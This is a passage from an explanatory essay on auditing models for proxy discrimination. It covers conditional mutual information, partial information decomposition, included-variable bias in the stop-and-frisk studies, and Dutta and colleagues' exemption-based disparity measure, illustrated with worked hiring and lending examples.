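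This makes a large difference to the Canadian numbers. By Chavez's count, English is the first official language of 82.5% of immigrants, but only 46.4% speak mainly English at home. As a rough check, we can count only the immigrants who speak mainly English or French at home and assume that other Canadians speak their first official language there. The immigrant share then falls to about 15% of English speakers and 6% of French speakers. English speakers are still more likely than French speakers to be immigrants, so the contrast with the United States probably does not depend on the definition.

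The two countries also define "immigrant" differently. The American figures count all foreign-born people as immigrants. Under the definitions in the Migration Policy Institute's *State Language Data*, that includes students on temporary visas and people without legal status, but not anyone born in Puerto Rico or born abroad to an American parent. The Canadian figures count as immigrants only people who have at some point held permanent residence, and they leave out foreign students altogether.

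How languages are grouped can also change the results. Dietrich and Hernandez count Haitian separately from French in their birthplace figures but combine the two in a table of long-term trends. Counting Haitian as French would raise the foreign-born share of French speakers in the United States from 49% to 58%.

None of these categories separates someone who arrived last year from someone who arrived as a baby, or shows whether a person born in the country has immigrant parents. Spanish is the clearest case. Of the 42 million people who speak it at home in the United States, 55% were born American citizens, so a lender that assumed Spanish speakers were immigrants would be wrong about most of them, even though they are about 15 times as likely to be foreign-born as people who speak only English.

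### Which population should decide

The association can also change within a country. Tschantz describes a hiring model with an input feature that has no correlation with T worldwide, a strong one in the United States, none in Georgia and a strong one in Atlanta. The seller markets the model worldwide, but only American employers use it, particularly in Georgia and most of all in Atlanta. Tschantz asks whether the feature has enough capacity to count as a proxy and leaves the question open.

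An association within one country can disappear in worldwide data without much coincidence. The association can be measured as the gap in the probability of T between people with and without the feature. If the feature is equally common everywhere, the gap in a large area is the average of the gaps in its parts, weighted by population. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a gap of 48 percentage points there would disappear worldwide if the average gap elsewhere were just 2 points in the other direction. Finding no association in worldwide data is therefore weak evidence about any one country. It would take more of a coincidence for a gap in Atlanta to disappear across Georgia. If half of Georgia's people lived in Atlanta, the rest of the state would need an equally large gap in the opposite direction.

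The seller might prefer to use everyone in its market because it can collect those data before it knows who will buy the model. But the model will assess almost none of these people. A Canadian bank that relied on a seller's pooled audit of both countries would conclude that its French-speaking customers were more likely than its other customers to be immigrants, when French speakers in Canada are less likely to be.

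The training data are a better place to measure the association when the question is what the model has learned. Training on worldwide records with no information about location gives a model no statistical basis for using the feature as a stand-in for T, whereas training on records from Atlanta does. But if the first model uses the feature for some other reason, its decisions in Atlanta can still affect the two groups unequally. Tschantz also warns that the parties may dispute whether a proxy is real when the training and audit samples contain different associations.

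To judge the effect on applicants, it is better to average over the people the model assesses, because its decisions affect them. Suppose 60% of them are in Atlanta, 20% elsewhere in Georgia and 20% in the rest of the country, and that the gap is 40 points in Atlanta and in the rest of the country, but 40 points in the opposite direction elsewhere in Georgia. The average gap is then 24 points, compared with zero worldwide. But this average understates the gap in Atlanta and has the wrong direction for the rest of Georgia, so the auditor should also report the gap for each place.

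Dividing the population further produces smaller groups, which can show associations by chance. Tschantz also doubts that existing methods for enforcing fairness across many subgroups would work for proxies without "an explosion in the number of proxies". Tschantz tentatively suggests speaking of proxies for particular populations, but someone must still decide which populations matter.

An auditor can defensibly stop dividing applicants into smaller groups once the model's inputs no longer distinguish between those groups. If the model receives an applicant's city, or can infer it from other inputs, it can treat the same feature differently in Atlanta and Savannah, so the auditor needs a figure for each city. Otherwise, the model has to treat the feature the same way in both cities, though the people affected may still differ. An employer that hires only in Atlanta can simply test the feature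 on its own applicants, but it would have to repeat the test before using the model at a new office in Savannah.

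## How conditioning can hide a proxy

Testing each feature while holding all the other inputs fixed would expose the proxies in the XOR and language examples, but it would miss some much more obvious ones. When two inputs carry the same information about the protected attribute, neither adds any information once the other is known.

### Copies and near-copies

Suppose a lender merged two old databases that each recorded T under a different name. The resulting columns, P₁ and P₂, both equal T for every applicant, and half of the applicants have T = 1. Each column alone gives the full 1 bit of information about T. But P₁ adds nothing once P₂ is known, because P₂ already determines T, so I(P₁;T|P₂) = 0. Likewise, I(P₂;T|P₁) = 0. An auditor who tested each column while holding the other fixed would clear both, even though each is a perfect proxy, and the lender would keep them.

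Exact copies are easy to find because their columns match, but near-copies are harder. Let P₁ and P₂ be two readings of T with independent errors, each correct for 90% of people in both groups. Each reading alone gives 0.53 bits, the same as 90% accuracy gave in the XOR example.

The two readings agree for 82% of people, because both are right for 81% and both are wrong for 1%. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, which leaves 1 bit. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.26 bits, so the two readings together give 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 bits. The first reading alone gives 0.53 bits, so by the chain rule the second adds only 0.74 − 0.53 = 0.21 bits.

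Further readings of the same quality make each one look less important:

| Number of readings | Information from all of them | What each adds to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.74 bits | 0.21 bits |
| 3 | 0.86 bits | 0.12 bits |
| 5 | 0.96 bits | 0.03 bits |

A majority vote of five readings identifies 99% of people correctly. But an auditor who flagged only features that added at least 0.05 bits of information to the rest would flag none of the five readings.

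### Removing one feature at a time

A leave-one-out test applies the same idea to a trained model. The auditor trains a classifier to predict T from all the inputs, then retrains it without one input and measures how much worse it does. With exact copies, it does no worse. With two 90% readings, the result depends on which score the auditor uses. Accuracy is 90% with either one reading or both, because when the readings disagree, the classifier can only guess. But removing one reading lowers the AUC from 0.97 to 0.90. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that neither reading mattered, although removing both would reduce accuracy to 50%.

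In the XOR example, by contrast, removing either feature leaves no information about T. A leave-one-out test is therefore good at finding features that predict T only in combination, but it often misses features that can replace each other.

Auditors can also remove a feature to see whether the lender's own model still produces decisions associated with T. Tschantz distinguishes two ways to do this. The auditor can keep the trained model and blank out P, for example by giving everyone the average value, or retrain the model without P.

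Suppose the model's score is 0.5·P₁ + 0.5·P₂, where both columns are copies of T, and the lender rejects anyone who scores above 0.5. If the auditor replaces P₁ with its average of 0.5, the scores change from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75, but every decision stays the same. If the model had put all its weight on P₁, this replacement would have given everyone the same score and removed the association with T. Retraining without P₁ would then have restored the association through P₂. Replacing a column with its average shows how the finished model works, while retraining without it shows what the lender would achieve by deleting it.

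### Screening off

A variable screens off P from T when P and T are associated overall but independent among people who share the same value of that variable. This can happen in a causal chain. In a segregated city, ethnic group affects which block people live on, and the block determines the postcode, so the arrows run from group to block to postcode. The two postcodes in the loan example might each contain two blocks:

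| Block | Postcode | Group A | Group B | Share in group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | East | 190 | 10 | 95% |
| 2 | East | 110 | 90 | 55% |
| 3 | West | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| 4 | West | 10 | 190 | 5% |

Postcode alone gives 0.19 bits of information about an applicant's group, and block alone gives 0.36. Everyone on a block has the same postcode, so a lender that knows the block learns nothing more about the group from the postcode. A lender that knows only the postcode gains 0.17 bits by learning the block.

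Screening off also happens when two variables have a common cause. Suppose the protected attribute is a chronic illness such as asthma, and the blocks beside a motorway have dirtier air. The block a person lives on affects both their risk of asthma and their postcode. Postcode is therefore associated with asthma across the city, but not among people who live on the same block.

The chain and the common cause produce the same pattern of independence, so an auditor cannot distinguish them using these figures alone. Some definitions of a proxy still treat them differently. Kilbertus and colleagues require a proxy to be a causal descendant of T, which is true of postcode in the chain but not in the asthma example. Tschantz doubts that this requirement matches what people mean by "proxy". An employer that wanted to avoid workers with expensive healthcare could ask applicants whether they were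 willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness and low healthcare costs, and neither causes the other, but the answer would still help the employer guess whose healthcare would be expensive.

The auditor's finding about postcode holds only while the lender keeps the block in its data. As long as the block is there, deleting postcode doesn't change how well a model could infer the attribute. If the lender deletes the block and keeps postcode, postcode becomes the best remaining clue to location.

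### When a vanished association is reassuring

If I(P;T|X′) = 0, the chain rule gives I(P,X′;T) = I(X′;T), so the auditor also needs to know how much the other inputs reveal about T. If I(X′;T) is also close to zero, P reveals almost nothing about T, alone or in combination with the other inputs. If I(X′;T) is large, as with the two exact copies, where it is 1 bit, the zero shows only that the other inputs already contain any information P has about T.

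A feature that is linked to group only through the model's other inputs may do no extra harm if the lender has a good reason to keep those inputs. Suppose income differs between groups, and the size of the loan people request depends on their income but not otherwise on their group. If the lender is entitled to use income, adding loan size gives the model no new information about group. If the lender is not entitled to use income, deleting it will not be enough, because loan size still carries some of the same information about group.

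This reasoning assumes that the model can use the other inputs fully. In the XOR example, a linear regression could recover T only if the lender supplied an extra column, such as the XOR of the two bits. That column equals T, but it adds no information about T once both bits are known. A conditional test based on mutual information would therefore fail to flag the one column that turned a harmless model into a discriminating one.

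### Comparing models with and without the protected attribute

A different test uses T as the control. If a model uses P only as a substitute for T, it should give P less weight when T is available. The auditor trains one model with T and one without, then compares how much each uses P. Morris and colleagues, for example, compared P's coefficients. Tschantz traces this approach to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The approach is named after omitted-variable bias, the distortion in a regression that leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with a variable it includes.

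In an ordinary linear regression, the distortion has an exact formula:

b = β_P + β_T · d.

Here b is P's coefficient in the model without T, β_P and β_T are the coefficients of P and T in the model with both, and d is the slope from regressing T on P alone. For a reading that is right 90% of the time, the average of T is 0.9 when P is 1 and 0.1 when P is 0, so d = 0.8.

| What the outcome depends on | P's coefficient with T | P's coefficient without T |
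|---|---|---|
| P only | 1 | 1 |
| T only | 0 | 0.8 |
| P and T equally | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the first row, the model uses P for its own predictive value, even though P is also a good guide to T. In the second, the model uses P only as a stand-in for T. In the third, 0.4 of the 0.9 comes from P standing in for T.

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, base a remedy on this comparison. They train the model with T, so that P does not absorb T's weight, and then give everyone the same value of T when making predictions. In the third row, this would keep P's weight at 0.5 instead of letting it rise to 0.9. They report improved fairness on several real datasets with very little loss of accuracy. Their proofs assume that the model combines the other features into a single score that works in the same direction for both groups, so they do not cover a feature that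 counts in favour of one group and against the other.

Tschantz objects that the test assumes the algorithm will switch from P to T when it can, which need not happen if both predict the outcome equally well. Suppose P, T and the outcome are all identical. Without T, P has a coefficient of 1. With T, the result depends on the method:

| Method | P's coefficient with T | What the auditor would conclude |
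|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.5 | P is partly a proxy |
| Lasso, if it drops P | 0 | P is entirely a proxy |
| Lasso, if it drops T | 1 | P is not a proxy |

Ridge regression and the lasso both add a penalty for large coefficients. Ridge regression penalises their squares, so two coefficients of 0.5 incur a smaller penalty (0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5) than coefficients of 1 and 0 (1 + 0 = 1). The lasso penalises their absolute values, which add up to 1 however it divides the weight between the two variables, so which variable it drops can depend on small accidents in the data. All three models make the same predictions, apart from a slight shrinkage due to the penalty. The auditor could also swap the two variables and conclude that T was a proxy for P, and Tschantz says that only knowledge of the subject can determine which is the proxy.

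Extra copies make the ridge result even less informative. If a model has ten copies of T, each gets a weight of about 0.1, and adding T itself lowers this only to 0.09. Including T in training and then holding it constant for everyone also fails as a remedy. With T and one exact copy, ridge regression gives each a weight of 0.5, so the scores still separate the two groups perfectly through the copy.

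The test can also give a false alarm. Tschantz imagines a P and a T that both predict the outcome but are unrelated. If P costs more to obtain and either is accurate enough alone, a model will use T when T is available and P only when it isn't. Its use of P then depends on the absence of T, although P carries no information about T.

### Which controls belong in a study of discrimination

Discrimination researchers face a similar problem when they choose what to control for. They usually measure the association between T and a decision, while the tests above mostly measure T's association with an input. A common method, sometimes called kitchen-sink regression, compares decisions across groups after adjusting for every recorded factor.

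Suppose the lender in the loan example approves everyone in the west and refuses everyone in the east. It approves 25% of group A and 75% of group B, but within each postcode the two groups have the same approval rate. A researcher who controlled for postcode would therefore find no racial disparity, even though the lender refuses 75% of group A.

This will happen with any model that does not receive T, as long as the researcher controls fully for its inputs, because people with identical inputs get identical predictions, whatever their group. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) notes that an audit with these controls will usually find, correctly, that race had no direct effect on the decisions. The paper instead aims to measure whether people with equal qualifications or equal risk get different decisions.

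The legal scholar Ian Ayres coined the term "included-variable bias" for the distortion caused by controlling for a variable that does not justify the decision. He illustrated it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case about a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most Black employees, and the Court found that it had little relation to job performance. Controlling for the diploma would have hidden the racial effect that the Court was considering.

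In their *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, Jung and colleagues reduce the case to a few equations. Half of the employees are Black and half are white. The company promotes only employees with a diploma, and their probability of promotion rises with experience and averages 50%. If ρ is the correlation between being Black and having a diploma, the gap in promotion rates is ρ/2 among employees with equal experience, but zero among those who also have the same diploma status. With ρ = −0.4, 30% of Black employees and 70% of white employees have a diploma. The company then promotes 15% of Black employees and 35% of white employees, a gap of 20 percentage points that disappears when the regression includes the diploma.

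Jung and colleagues measured the effect in records of 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York City police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they believe the person has a weapon. They frisked 44% of the white, 57% of the Black and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians they stopped. The researchers used the stops from the first two years to estimate each person's risk of carrying a weapon from the recorded information, then compared frisk rates at equal risk in the last two years.

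| Controls | Gap between Black or Hispanic and white pedestrians |
|---|---|
| None | 13 to 14 percentage points |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 3 to 4 points |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 15 points |

The full set of controls reduced the gap so much partly because it included factors such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. Adjusting for risk alone made the gap slightly larger than the raw gap because stopped white pedestrians were more likely to be armed. Their average estimated risk was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians.

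The risk estimates may be wrong because officers see things they do not record and find weapons only on people they frisk. Jung and colleagues calculated that large gaps would remain even if the estimates were wrong by an average of 0.85 percentage points, half the rate at which frisks turned up a weapon. When they discarded 20 variables describing the reasons for the stop, the estimates changed by an average of 0.7 percentage points.

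*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), an earlier version of the work, includes a simulation of ten million stops based on the police data, in which the decision to frisk was independent of race, given the other recorded facts. A regression with every control correctly found similar frisk rates for all groups. But Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked compared with white pedestrians at the same risk.

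Researchers can still use controls that are relevant to the work. *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* (Grossman, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) contrasts the diploma requirement in *Griggs* with a company's requirement that its software engineers have a computer science degree. A disproportionately small share of computer scientists are Black, but the degree teaches skills that the job needs, so it is reasonable to compare applicants who have one. Although both requirements are correlated with race, they differ in their relevance to the work.

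Leaving out a legitimate control can also hide a disparity. *Evaluating Effects of Multilevel Interventions on Disparity in Health and Healthcare Decisions* gives an example from high blood pressure treatment. Black participants are often younger than white ones, and younger adults are more likely to get their blood pressure under control. Comparing the two groups without adjusting for age could therefore hide the barriers Black participants face.

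Location is harder to classify because, as Jung and colleagues point out, home ZIP codes are highly correlated with race but may also contain information relevant to a decision. Ayres suggested including every variable but capping its coefficient at a justifiable level, which is hard to determine in practice. Adjusting for risk is one way to do this, because each variable then counts only as far as it predicts the relevant outcome. Someone still has to decide which outcome is relevant and whether anything else can justify a difference.

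Police might have reasons to set different thresholds for frisks in different neighbourhoods, so *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* adds controls for precinct and type of location. With these controls, the odds of a frisk for Hispanic pedestrians fell from 1.9 to 1.6 times those of white pedestrians at equal risk, while the odds for Black pedestrians stayed at about 2.0 times. In the later study, Jung and colleagues divided the precincts into three groups by the racial make-up of the people stopped there and found broadly similar gaps in each. The result was least certain in the precincts with the fewest white people among those stopped, where an average error of 0.7 points in the risk estimates could have reversed the gap.

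## Synergy, redundancy and false alarms in conditional measures

A proxy can have zero conditional association with T, and a positive conditional association is also hard to interpret. The conditional mutual information I(P;T|X′) is the sum of the information about T that only P provides and the information that P and the other inputs provide only in combination. The second kind can be present even when a decision has nothing to do with T.

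### Four kinds of information

Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, separates the two. It divides the information that features A and B give about T into four parts, none of them negative:

I(T;A,B) = Uni(T:A|B) + Uni(T:B|A) + Red(T:A,B) + Syn(T:A,B).

Unique information (Uni) comes from only one of the features. Redundancy (Red) is information that both provide, and synergy (Syn) is information that neither provides alone. Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use location data to illustrate redundancy and synergy. A ZIP code and a county may carry redundant information about race, while the individual digits of the ZIP code may reveal nothing about race until they are combined.

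Two further equations connect the parts to quantities an auditor can measure:

I(T;A) = Uni(T:A|B) + Red(T:A,B)

I(T;A|B) = Uni(T:A|B) + Syn(T:A,B)

Conditioning on B therefore removes the redundancy and adds the synergy. The table applies this to four earlier examples.

| A and B | I(T;A) | I(T;A\|B) | Unique to A | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and X₁ in the XOR example | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
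| Two exact copies of T | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Postcode and home ownership | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Two readings of T, each 90% accurate | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.21 |

The equations alone determine the first two rows. In the XOR example, I(T;P) is zero, so its two parts are both zero and all of the conditional association is synergy. The last two rows need more than the equations, because there are three equations and four unknowns. For postcode and home ownership, the equations show only that synergy exceeds redundancy by 0.002 bits.

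### Rival definitions of the parts

The table uses a definition from Bertschinger and colleagues that is common in fairness research. The unique information in A is the lowest value of I(T;A|B) across all possible populations in which A and B each have the same relationship to T as in the real one. A and B may be related to each other differently in these populations. The idea is that A has unique information only if there is some task in which knowing A would be more useful than knowing B.

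By this standard, home ownership has no unique information about group, because anyone who knew applicants' postcodes could produce an equally good clue by misrecording 12% of them. All 0.11 bits from home ownership are therefore redundant, and the other figures in the row follow from this.

The last row is harder to accept. Neither reading is better than the other, so neither has unique information, and the 0.21 bits that the second reading adds count as synergy. But the readings have independent errors, so it would be just as natural to say that each contributes something of its own, and the equations would allow all 0.21 bits to be unique.

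Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, report a similar criticism, that this definition overestimates redundancy by inflating the correlation between the features. They count at least 19 approaches to the decomposition and find no consensus on which is best. Williams and Beer's own measure assigns one bit of redundancy to two independent fair bits when T records both, even though the bits share no information.

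Later definitions avoid this in different ways. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (Kolchinsky, 2022) starts from a rule for when one source is more informative than another. Pointwise definitions, such as the one in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition Using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, allow negative parts, which can represent misinformation. In *Extracting Unique Information Through Markov Relations*, Gurushankar, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) wanted a variable that a fair model could use, rather than just an amount of information. Their method can give two different values for redundancy, depending on which feature the calculation starts with.

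No definition can have every property that researchers have proposed, because some of the properties contradict one another. Researchers are still finding such conflicts, as in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) and *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026).

Researchers still use the method despite the disagreement. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) applies the same four parts to language models. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) advise choosing a definition to suit the problem. They also warn that the number of parts grows so quickly with the number of variables that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more. An auditor with dozens of inputs would have to group them,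 for example by treating P as one source and all the other inputs as the second.

### How conditioning creates an association

Synergy can arise between two unrelated variables. Suppose 400 people apply for a programming job, with 100 in each combination of gender and ability. A coding test awards one point for high ability and, unfairly, one point for being a man.

| Test score | Women, low ability | Women, high ability | Men, low ability | Men, high ability |
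|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Gender and ability are independent among the 400 applicants. But among the 200 who scored 1, everyone with high ability is a woman and everyone with low ability is a man. Ability therefore gives one bit of information about gender for half the applicants and none for the rest, whose score already reveals their gender. The conditional association is 0.5 bits, all of it synergy.

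Researchers in causal inference call the test score a collider, because it is a common effect of two causes. Once the effect is known, learning about one cause gives information about the other. An applicant with one point and low ability must have received the point for being a man. The XOR example has the same structure, since T and X₁ together determine P.

An auditor can condition on a collider by accident. If the employer kept records only of applicants who scored at least 1, all the women in the records would have high ability, compared with half the men.

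Whether ability counts as a proxy for gender depends on the definition. Gender does not affect ability in this example, so ability does not meet Kilbertus and colleagues' requirement that a proxy be a causal descendant of the protected attribute. But ability contributes to capacity, because the test score alone gives 0.5 bits of information about gender, while the score minus ability determines gender exactly.

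A causal requirement would therefore overlook a feature that a model needs to recover gender. But flagging every feature with a conditional association would count against an employer that ignored the biased test and hired on ability alone. The auditor has to find out whether the model uses ability by itself or uses it to extract gender from the test score.

### The job advertisement

Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions*, ask this kind of question about decisions. They call a feature critical if an employer has good reason to use it even if it disadvantages a group. Examples are a coding test for safety-critical software and weightlifting ability for firefighters. Other features, such as names, postcodes or reference letters, may improve the predictions but should not add to the disparity.

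Let C be the critical features and G the rest. The disparity that C accounts for is exempt, and the aim is to measure the non-exempt remainder.

The method requires a structural causal model, which specifies how each feature arises from T and from hidden factors U, such as ability, that are independent of T. A decision is counterfactually fair if changing T while keeping U fixed never changes the decision. Dutta and colleagues define the total disparity as I(T;Ŷ|U), which is zero exactly when the decision is counterfactually fair.

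Dutta and colleagues' job advertisement example shows why I(T;Ŷ) is not enough. A company shows an advertisement for a software job only to skilled men and unskilled women. If T = 1 for men, skill = 1 for skilled people, and Ŷ = 1 when the company withholds the advertisement, then Ŷ = T xor skill. With equal numbers in the four groups, half the men and half the women see the advertisement, so I(T;Ŷ) = 0. But every skilled man sees it and no skilled woman does. The total disparity is 1 bit, and they call it masked because it does not appear in the overall figures.

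The same formula can be harmless. If the second bit were a random coin flip instead of skill, XOR would scramble gender and could even protect people from discrimination. The objection to the advertisement depends on what the second bit means, which a calculation in bits does not measure.

### Six hiring examples

Dutta and colleagues compare possible measures on six small examples, in which T, U₁ and U₂ are independent fair bits. The values in bits follow from the definitions.

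| | C | G | Ŷ | Non-exempt disparity? | I(T;Ŷ) | I(T;Ŷ\|C) | Uni(T:Ŷ\|C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T + U₁ | U₂ | T + U₁ + U₂ | No | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | U₁ | T + U₂ | T + U₁ + U₂ | Yes | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 3 | T + U₁ | U₁ | U₁ | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | U₁ | T | T xor U₁ | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | None | T and U₁ | T xor U₁ | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | T + U₁ | U₁ | T | Yes | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

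In the first two examples, a biased test affects the hiring score. The resulting disparity is exempt in Example 1, where the test is critical, but not in Example 2, where it isn't. Example 2 also shows a weakness of equalised odds, a common fairness criterion that requires Ŷ to be independent of T among people with the same true outcome Y. If past hiring scores contained the bias, a model that reproduced them perfectly would still satisfy the criterion.

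Example 3 uses the coding test from the previous table. The company also reviews applicants' online code samples, which reveal their ability, and hires on ability alone. It hires half of the men and half of the women, and gender has no influence on the decision. But among applicants who scored 1 on the test, it hires all 100 women and none of the 100 men. An auditor who conditioned on the test score would conclude that the company discriminates against men.

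Examples 4 and 5 both use the job advertisement. In Example 4, skill is a critical feature, and conditioning on C reveals the disparity. Example 5 has no critical features to condition on.

Example 6 has the same inputs as Example 3, but the company subtracts the ability score from the test score and bases hiring on the difference, which equals gender. The only causal path from gender to the decision runs through the coding test, which is exempt. A rule that exempted every influence that passes through a critical feature would therefore clear the company.

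Dutta and colleagues reject that result because the test alone gives only 0.5 bits about gender, while the decision reveals the full bit. The other 0.5 bits are synergy between the test and the ability score, so they count that half as non-exempt. The company's entitlement to use the test would be a weak defence here, because the company discards the part of the score that measures ability, which was the reason for exempting the test.

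Conditional association gives the wrong answer in Examples 3 and 5, and unique information does so in Examples 4 and 5. The dispute over definitions does not affect these results, because in all six examples the three equations and the rule against negative parts are enough to determine the unique information.

### What a measure should do

Dutta and colleagues use the examples to derive six requirements for a measure of non-exempt disparity. They then check three measures that an auditor could calculate from data alone. The third also conditions on some non-critical features, G′, that the auditor chooses.

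| Requirement | Uni(T:Ŷ\|C) | I(T;Ŷ\|C) | I(T;Ŷ\|C,G′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Is zero if T has no influence on the decision | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| 2. Is positive if the decision has unique information about T that is not in C | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| 3. Detects masked non-exempt disparity | No | Only if C supplies the mask | Only if C and G′ supply the mask |
| 4. Equals the total disparity if no feature is critical | No | No | No |
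| 5. Never rises when a feature becomes critical | Yes | No | No |
| 6. Is zero if every feature is critical | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the third requirement, the measure should also be zero if T influences the decision only through C and no hidden factor affects both C and the decision by separate routes. Example 6 does not meet this condition, because ability affects the coding test and separately affects the decision through the ability score.

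Unique information is the cautious choice because it never raises a false alarm about a counterfactually fair model. But masked disparity is not all it can miss. Suppose C matches T 90% of the time, and the decision copies a non-critical feature that also matches T 90% of the time, with independent errors. The conditional association is 0.21 bits, but the unique information is zero under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, as in the first table. The measure would therefore miss a decision based entirely on a non-exempt proxy for T.

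Dutta and colleagues propose a measure that meets all six requirements:

M = min Uni((T,Uₐ) : (Ŷ,U_b) | C).

The minimum is over every way of dividing the hidden factors into two groups, Uₐ and U_b. Uₐ contains the factors that already obscure T inside the critical features, and U_b contains those that obscure T later, when the model makes its decision.

In Example 1, putting U₁ in the first group and U₂ in the second gives zero. In Example 2, the four possible divisions give 1, 1, 1.5 and 1.5 bits, so M is 1 bit, of which 0.31 bits are visible in I(T;Ŷ) and 0.69 are masked. M is zero in Example 3, 1 bit in Examples 4 and 5, and 0.5 bits in Example 6.

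Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that the six requirements do not uniquely determine this formula. The requirements specify when the measure should be zero and when it should rise or fall, but they leave its size mostly unspecified.

### Why data alone cannot be enough

The proposed measure requires the causal model, and Dutta and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from data alone can meet all six requirements. They do this by comparing two companies that use the same decision rule, Ŷ = C xor G.

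| | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical feature, C | T xor U | U |
| Other feature, G | T | T |
| Decision, C xor G | U | T xor U |
| Influence of T on the decision | None | Reverses every decision |

Company 1's model unscrambles test scores that gender had scrambled, whereas Company 2's model scrambles test scores that measured skill correctly. The measure must be zero for Company 1 under the first requirement and positive for Company 2 under the third.

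But the two companies' records look the same. In both, C is a uniformly random bit, independent of T, G equals T, and Ŷ is the XOR of C and T, so any measure calculated from the records gives both companies the same value. Inspecting the model or changing its inputs to see how it responds does not help either, because both companies use the same rule. To tell the companies apart, the auditor has to know how the test score came about.

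The proof relies on exact balance. If U equalled 1 for 40% of people, the test score would be associated with gender at the first company but not at the second, and an auditor could see the difference in the records. *A Review of Partial Information Decomposition in Algorithmic Fairness and Explainability* (Dutta and Hamman, 2023) accordingly links the difficult cases to violations of faithfulness, the assumption that XOR breaks. If U were nearly balanced, an auditor would still need a very large sample to detect the difference, as with XOR.

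### A test with simulated advertisements

Dutta and colleagues tested the measures on simulated job advertisements, where they knew the causal model and so could calculate the true non-exempt disparity. They trained neural networks in four scenarios, reaching about 99% accuracy in each, and then retrained them with five penalties, based on the three measures in the table, the overall association between T and the decision, and equalised odds.

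In one scenario, a newspaper was hiring an editor, and political inclination was the protected attribute. In the past, the newspaper had favoured people with high scores for both writing and political alignment with the paper. To appear neutral, it had also included people with low scores for both. Its rule required the square of the sum of the two scores to be at least 0.5.

Almost all the resulting disparity was non-exempt and masked. Even strong penalties on overall association, unique information or violations of equalised odds had little effect on it. The two conditional penalties reduced it but also lowered accuracy. In another scenario, where a non-critical feature masked the disparity, only the penalty that conditioned on that feature worked. The researchers had used their knowledge of the causal model to choose that feature.

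In the last scenario, the protected attribute was being a native English speaker. Native speakers had an advantage in the writing score, but past decisions depended only on writing skill and interests, so an accurate model had to remove the advantage, as in Example 3. The conditional penalties counted this correction as discrimination. Acting on this false alarm made the model much less accurate and slightly increased its true non-exempt disparity.

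Real data do not allow this check. Dutta and colleagues also trained models on US census records to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute and weekly working hours as the critical feature. Penalizing the overall association between predictions and gender reduced it, but left the association given working hours higher than the overall one. Part of that conditional association was synergy, and without a causal model the researchers could not tell whether it was masked discrimination or a false alarm.

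### The same parts in other fairness criteria

Hamman and Dutta use the decomposition to compare three standard fairness criteria. Statistical parity requires Ŷ to be independent of T. Equalised odds requires the same among people with the same true outcome Y, and predictive parity requires Y to be independent of T among people with the same prediction. Each criterion has a gap, measured in bits, that is zero when a model satisfies it:

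I(T;Ŷ) = Uni(T:Ŷ|Y) + Red(T:Ŷ,Y)

I(T;Ŷ|Y) = Uni(T:Ŷ|Y) + Syn(T:Ŷ,Y)

I(T;Y|Ŷ) = Uni(T:Y|Ŷ) + Syn(T:Ŷ,Y)

Four hiring models isolate the parts one at a time.

| Model | Statistical parity gap | Equalised odds gap | Predictive parity gap | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires one group only, though both are equally qualified | 1 | 1 | 0 | Unique to Ŷ |
| Predicts perfectly, but qualification matches group 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | Redundancy |
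| Hires the qualified from one group and the unqualified from the other | 0 | 1 | 1 | Synergy |
| Ignores group, but qualification matches group 90% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | Unique to Y |

The third model is the job advertisement example with qualification in place of skill. It passes statistical parity and completely fails the other two criteria. Hamman and Dutta point out that their main results hold under any definition of the four parts, so the dispute over definitions matters less here than when an auditor has to report the size of one part.

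### Who supplies the causal model and the exemptions

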